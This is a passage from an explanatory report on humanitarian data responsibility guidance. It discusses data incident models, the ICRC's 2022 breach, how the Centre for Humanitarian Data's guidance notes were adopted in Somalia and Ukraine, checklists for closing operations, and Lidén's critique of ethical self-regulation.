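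Many of the same concerns now appear in advice on AI. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Ethical AI use and decision making in humanitarian work* (2026) covers collecting only necessary data, informed consent, groups missing from the data, and the unfair allocation of resources. It also holds humans responsible for any decision that AI supports. However, staff can now start using the technology more easily. The Centre expected a peer review to take one or two months, which is reasonable for a forecasting model that will guide aid for years but too slow for a field officer who wants to paste interview notes into a chatbot the same day. A clear code of conduct and a short checklist are more useful to that officer than an audit.

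### The four parts of an incident

Suppose the survey goes ahead as first planned, and armed men raid the NGO's office and take its hard drives. The Centre for Humanitarian Data uses a similar raid to explain a data incident's four parts, which come from a model by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The threat source is the armed group, and the threat event is the raid. The vulnerability, which lets the raid do damage, is the lack of encryption. The adverse impact is the armed group's access to the data.

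In his interview with Digital Impact, Campo described the impact differently, as the use of the data to find, injure or kill members of an ethnic minority. The incident note's version is more useful in an emergency, because the NGO has an incident to deal with as soon as the drives are gone. If it waited until someone was hurt, it would be too late to warn people. Campo's colleague Jos Berens added that deleting names would not have protected the minority, since the attackers needed only to know where the group lived.

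Campo advised organisations to concentrate on vulnerabilities instead of trying to imagine every attacker. An NGO can encrypt its drives and avoid collecting dangerous data even though it cannot remove an armed group. In the Centre's second example, nobody has told staff to limit what they collect, so they record whether pregnant women are married. A later breach puts the unmarried women at greater risk of violence. An impact assessment at the planning stage could have found this weakness.

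### The five steps of a response

The Centre bases its procedure on the industry practice of the International Organisation for Standardisation:

1. Notify: the person who detects the incident reports it through the organisation's usual channels.
2. Classify: a technical expert decides what kind of incident it is and how severe, even if it has caused no harm.
3. Treat: an expert corrects the vulnerability and limits the damage.
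4. Close: staff record what they did and tell the person who reported the incident that it is over.
5. Learn: the organisation keeps this information as evidence and for use in similar incidents.

No step requires the organisation to tell people that it has lost their data. After the raid, the families would need a warning more urgently than the NGO would need a record of its response. Relying on technical experts is a related weakness, because someone who understands encryption may not know which families are in danger. But the Centre recommends that each organisation write its own procedure and name the teams responsible for every step, so an organisation could add a warning to affected people and a role for staff who know the area.

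The last step also depends on people being willing to talk about incidents. Berens said that organisations have no clear incentive to disclose them and several reasons not to, including reputational damage, the risk of a copycat attack, and partners becoming reluctant to share data. The Centre recommends rewarding staff who report problems, running realistic drills, and sharing known weaknesses with trusted organisations under controlled conditions.

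### The attack on the Red Cross

The ICRC was unusually open about the attack it disclosed in January 2022. It published a detailed account the following month. That account does not use the Centre's model, so dividing the attack into the same four parts is an interpretation:

- The threat source was a group of attackers whom the ICRC did not identify. It concluded that they had targeted it deliberately, because they had written some of their code specifically for its servers.
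- The threat event was a break-in on 9 November 2021 that gave them access to personal data. The ICRC presumed that they had copied it.
- The vulnerability was a known flaw in an authentication system, which the ICRC had not patched in time.
- The adverse impact was the exposure of data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families, and the disruption of the service that reconnects them.

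The Centre's five steps fit this attack less neatly. The ICRC discovered the intrusion on 18 January, 70 days after it began, so notification could not start until then. The ICRC began treatment by taking the servers offline, and it strengthened their security before restoring the service. It also set out to inform the people affected through phone calls, letters, public announcements and visits to remote communities, which goes further than the five steps. It published its account so other organisations could learn from the attack.

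The attack also shows a limit of impact assessments. In 2020 the Centre for Humanitarian Data had recommended the Red Cross and Red Crescent's data impact assessment for this same service as a model for others. An assessment can show that a database is dangerous and needs strong protection, but someone still has to install every security update when it comes out.

### When lawful use causes harm

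The Centre for Humanitarian Data holds that an incident can happen without a breach. Even legitimate collection, use or sharing of data may count if rumours, cultural sensitivities or politics cause it to do harm. Suppose the NGO publishes accurate totals of the tents it delivered to each neighbourhood. The figures identify nobody, and every manager has approved them. If a rumour then spreads that the NGO favours one ethnic group, and a crowd attacks its next delivery, the publication could count as an incident that a security team looking only for intruders would miss.

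Calling this an incident is useful because the five steps help organise the necessary work of protecting the drivers, explaining the figures to residents and recording what happened. The four parts are harder to apply, since the threat source could be the people who spread the rumour or the staff who published the totals. In the Centre's example of the pregnant women, the source is the staff's own data collection, although they meant no harm.

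The definition of a data incident risks becoming too broad. If an agency publishes accurate figures on child malnutrition and an angry government expels it, the publication has harmed the agency's work and the people who relied on it. Staff who record this as a data incident may conclude that they should keep such figures secret next time. The Centre gives no test for distinguishing careless uses of data from justified ones that provoke a hostile reaction. An organisation can reduce the problem by treating the label as a reason to review what happened without presuming fault. The review may find that the agency was right to publish the figures but should have prepared better for the government's response.

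## How widely the notes were used and what critics say

The guidance notes are voluntary, so their influence depends on whether aid workers read and act on them. The notes have circulated, and other guidance has reused some of them. It is less clear whether they have changed what aid workers do, because most of the evidence on practice concerns the IASC Guidance or the Centre's training.

### Who recommends the notes

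ALNAP lists the first eight notes, and other organisations also recommend them. CartONG's *Data responsibility in humanitarian actions*, a course page from an NGO that specialises in humanitarian data, presents the series next to the ICRC's data protection handbook. The Food Security Cluster, which coordinates food aid in emergencies, hosts the Centre's accountability note. *Data Responsibility for Refugee Children* (2024), a reading list for a set of webinars, includes that note and the one on approaches to data sharing among its 34 resources.

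The notes had some readers outside the aid sector. The 2020 paper *Big data, privacy and COVID-19* argued that people handling data in the pandemic should borrow from humanitarian practice where the law gave little guidance. It recommended the Centre's notes, particularly for cooperation between aid organisations, companies and governments.

Translation has been slow. *Data Responsibility Team*, the Centre for Humanitarian Data's list of that team's publications, dates the Arabic version of the cash note to October 2024, almost four years after the English original.

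A listing shows that an editor thought a note useful, but not how many people opened it. The Centre's overview of its data responsibility work gives no download figures, and even high figures would not show that readers had changed how they handle data.

### Reuse in other guidance

Citations are better evidence of use because they show what someone used a note for. The IASC cites three of the notes in the 2023 edition of its guidance and lists all eight notes from 2019 and 2020 among more than 100 works that informed the text.

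| Note | How the IASC uses it |
|---|---|
| Data incident management | Source for the definition of a data incident, and further reading on managing one |
| Statistical disclosure control | Source for the definition of microdata, and an example of how to anonymise data |
| Humanitarian data ethics | Background on how humanitarian ethics relates to data ethics |
| The other five notes | Entries in the list of references |

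The IASC borrowed more from the incident note than from the others. It tells every organisation to write a procedure that follows the note's five steps in the same order. It also asks that people harmed by an incident have a way to obtain correction or redress, which the five steps do not include.

The template for a *Data Sharing Agreement* that accompanies the IASC Guidance could make some of this advice binding. Two organisations complete it before one gives the other personal or sensitive data. It refers them to the Centre's note on impact assessments, and to the incident note in case something goes wrong. Under its incident clause, each party must notify the other, classify and treat the incident, and warn the people affected if necessary. If an NGO gave a health agency a list of patients under such an agreement and a thief stole the agency's laptop, the agency would have a contractual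 duty to tell the NGO, whereas the note only recommends a procedure. It is unclear how many organisations have signed agreements based on the template.

Much of this reuse is self-citation, because the Centre led the work on both the IASC Guidance and the OCHA Guidelines. But twenty organisations, including the ICRC and Médecins Sans Frontières, belonged to the group that drafted the first edition of the IASC Guidance, and the IASC's members endorsed it. The references therefore show that other agencies found the notes acceptable, though not that they had sought them out.

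The Centre now promotes only part of the series. In mid-2026 its overview page listed six resources, three of which were notes (on donors, accountability, and cash and voucher assistance). The page did not list the incident note, even though the IASC cites it more than the others. The Centre may have left it out because the IASC's own template for handling incidents has made it less necessary.

### Adoption in country responses

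The Centre reports that aid workers in 21 countries with a Humanitarian Response Plan, the joint plan for a country's aid, have adopted at least one action for data responsibility since 2021. The most common is an information sharing protocol. The actions come from the IASC Guidance, so the figure is only indirect evidence of how widely the notes are used. A country counts if its aid organisations have agreed on one protocol, whether or not their staff have read the notes.

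The figure also suggests that adoption slowed after rapid early uptake. In April 2023 the IASC said that practitioners had already used its guidance in at least twenty "response contexts". The two counts may not measure exactly the same thing, but they show little sign of further spread over the next three years.

The Data Responsibility Working Group, which the Centre co-chairs with UNHCR, the International Organization for Migration and the Danish Refugee Council, maintains the IASC Guidance. Its *Examples of Data Responsibility in Practice* includes an account of adoption in Somalia, where the Centre helped OCHA's country office draft a protocol with sector coordinators and an information management working group. The country's senior aid officials endorsed the protocol in September 2021, and OCHA published it. The process took a good deal of negotiation between agencies, but the paper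 reports no results from the protocol.

Ukraine is a stronger example. At the start of the crisis in early 2022, aid organisations agreed on how to classify data by sensitivity. OCHA regularly updated the classification with the sector coordinators, who added exceptions for particular kinds of data. Data responsibility advisers also joined the group that coordinated cash aid.

According to the working group, the Ukrainian classification helped protect health facilities at risk of attack. The Centre's standard example about hospitals would lead one to expect this benefit, but the working group does not explain how the classification helped. Anyone can find a large city hospital on an ordinary map, so secrecy would have mattered most for temporary or relocated clinics. The accounts of Somalia and Ukraine do not mention the notes, although the note on approaches to data sharing recommends this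 kind of classification.

Outside these countries, written policies may still be rare. CODATA's *Strong demand for crisis data checklists but few in place* (2026) reports a survey by the scientific data committee and UNESCO. Most organisations working on disasters, crises and emergencies saw value in a checklist for crisis data policies, but few had one. The survey covered more than humanitarian aid and did not test the Centre's notes, but it suggests that even when plenty of advice is published, organisations may not turn it into their own policies.

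The Centre for Humanitarian Data has also trained nearly 500 staff of local organisations since 2023, in the Central African Republic, Lebanon, Myanmar, Somalia and Sudan. All work for partners that receive money from OCHA's pooled funds. They practise responding to lost laptops, break-ins, detained colleagues and requests for sensitive information. The total measures attendance, and the Centre does not say how much of the training material came from the notes.

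### Data left behind when operations close

The Centre's working draft of February 2025, *Data Responsibility in Rapid Scale Down or Closure of Operations*, deals with a problem that none of the eleven notes covers in detail. A French version followed in March. The Data Responsibility Working Group's French checklist on the same subject, *Responsabilité des données dans la réduction rapide de la taille*, is dated May 2025 and labelled a second working draft. It warns that an organisation that leaves in a hurry may lose data that others need to plan aid, or expose data that can hurt people.

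The checklist has nine steps:

1. List the data that the operation manages.
2. Decide which of it is still useful, and to whom.
3. Assess how sensitive it is.
4. Check whether the organisation can go on storing it safely.
5. Check whether partners could take it over.
6. Decide whether to keep, publish, transfer or destroy the data from each activity.
7. Review who has access.
8. Update the systems that track which aid activities are running.
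9. Tell affected people what will happen to their personal data.

Suppose the NGO behind the tent survey loses its funding and must leave within a month. It could publish its totals for each neighbourhood on HDX if they are not sensitive. It could transfer the list of households to an agency taking over its work, if that agency can protect the list and signs a data sharing agreement. If no agency can, and keeping the list is too risky, the NGO should destroy it. The checklist suggests first considering whether to make an aggregated version that is safe to keep or share. Where possible, families should also be able to ask for their data to be deleted.

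The order of the steps is questionable, because staff may start leaving in the first week and former employees who can still open the household list are an immediate danger. An NGO in a hurry would do better to review access first, before deciding what to do with each dataset.

### Lidén's criticism

In his 2025 article in the journal *Disasters*, Lidén examines the IASC Guidance as a case of ethical self-regulation, in which aid organisations govern their own use of data because legal and political oversight is limited. He gives three reasons why following it does not guarantee ethical conduct: people disagree on how to interpret the principles, organisations have conflicting commitments, and many lack the capacity to apply the principles.

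An invented example in the IASC Guidance illustrates the first two problems. An armed faction controls the north of a country and demands lists of aid recipients and detailed household data every month. Its members also stop aid convoys and demand electronic devices and passwords. After a data protection impact assessment, the aid organisations decide to share the personal data so that they can keep working in the area and avoid endangering their staff. They plan to notify the recipients and introduce safeguards against misuse.

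The safeguards are hard to trust because the aid organisations would have little control over the lists once the faction had them. Another team could follow the same procedure and refuse to share them. When principles conflict, the IASC tells organisations to seek the most positive impact for affected populations, but this doesn't settle whether losing access to food is worse than appearing on an armed group's list.

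The IASC concedes that many organisations lack the necessary skills, time and infrastructure, and that practice is often inconsistent even within a single response. In an undated conference paper, *What is digital ethics good for*, Lidén argues that voluntary rules reinforce a hierarchy between well-resourced agencies and smaller ones that cannot afford experts.

Lidén also warns of "ethics washing", in which an organisation fails to meet ethical standards without acknowledging it. The Centre's adoption figure of 21 doesn't show whether this is happening, because it would include a country whose aid organisations endorsed a protocol and then ignored it.

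His argument applies to some notes more than others. The note on statistical disclosure control leaves less room for disagreement, since two analysts who choose the same key variables and settings will calculate the same risk. The main obstacle to applying that note is capacity, because someone has to know how to use the software. The ethics and donor notes are more open to disputes over interpretation and to conflicting commitments, as when an NGO depends on the donor whose request it would like to refuse. The notes have less authority than the IASC Guidance, but ethics washing is probably a smaller danger, because an organisation gains little credit for announcing that it follows a five-page note.

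A 2025 scoping review, *Ethical implications related to processing of personal data and artificial intelligence*, found no humanitarian data protection guidance that gave practical help with every ethical concern in the literature. A document that did so would be far too long for most field staff. The review's more serious criticism is that the sector has too few mechanisms for monitoring harm. Without records of harm, neither the Centre nor its critics can tell whether the notes work. The IASC asks organisations to evaluate the impact of their actions but lets them choose their own indicators.

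### What can be said in reply

It is fairer to judge the guidance by whether people handle data better with it than without it, because few rules, including laws, guarantee good conduct. The best evidence on this comes from the local partners the Centre trained.

Asha Abdikadir Omar, of the Horn of Africa Peace Network in Somalia, told the Centre that her office now uses codes instead of names, locks its files and has clear rules on who may see them. She also trained her colleagues. Ahmed Ibrahim Mohamed, of Somali Humanitarian Relief Action, said his organisation used to collect more personal information than it needed. After the training, staff agreed on what was essential and changed their forms, which also saved time. In the Central African Republic, Lamine Keita of the country's humanitarian fund said the fund no longer received unnecessary personal information. In Sudan, mutual aid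 groups sorted their data with a traffic light system to decide what they could share.

These changes are specific and need few resources. They partly answer Lidén's point about capacity, because a small organisation can delete a question from a form without a lawyer. Collecting less also protects people when other safeguards fail, since nobody can seize information that was never recorded. But the Centre chose and published these accounts itself, and it offers no comparison with untrained organisations. The accounts also describe a course with live practice, and someone who only reads a note may change much less.

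The accounts do not resolve conflicts like the one with the armed faction, and Lidén discusses whether more legal regulation and political control should replace self-regulation. Law would help most where a court or regulator could enforce it, but *Public Actors Without Public Values* points out that international humanitarian organisations have immunities that protect them from most legal challenges. A new national law might therefore bind a local NGO but have little effect on the UN agency that funds it. In his conference paper, Lidén argues that people should expect ethics to have less regulatory power, but that neither law nor bureaucracy can replace a more reflective and inclusive ethics.

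Data protection law also tends to cover only personal data. A 2025 study in Malawi, *Examining the applicability of hard data protection law on demographically identifiable information*, asked aid workers about drone images, which can reveal where a group lives without identifying anyone. Only a small number were interviewed, and most agreed that the principles in the country's data protection bill could govern such images. But the bill applied directly only to information that identifies individuals, so aid organisations would have had to voluntarily apply its principles to the images.
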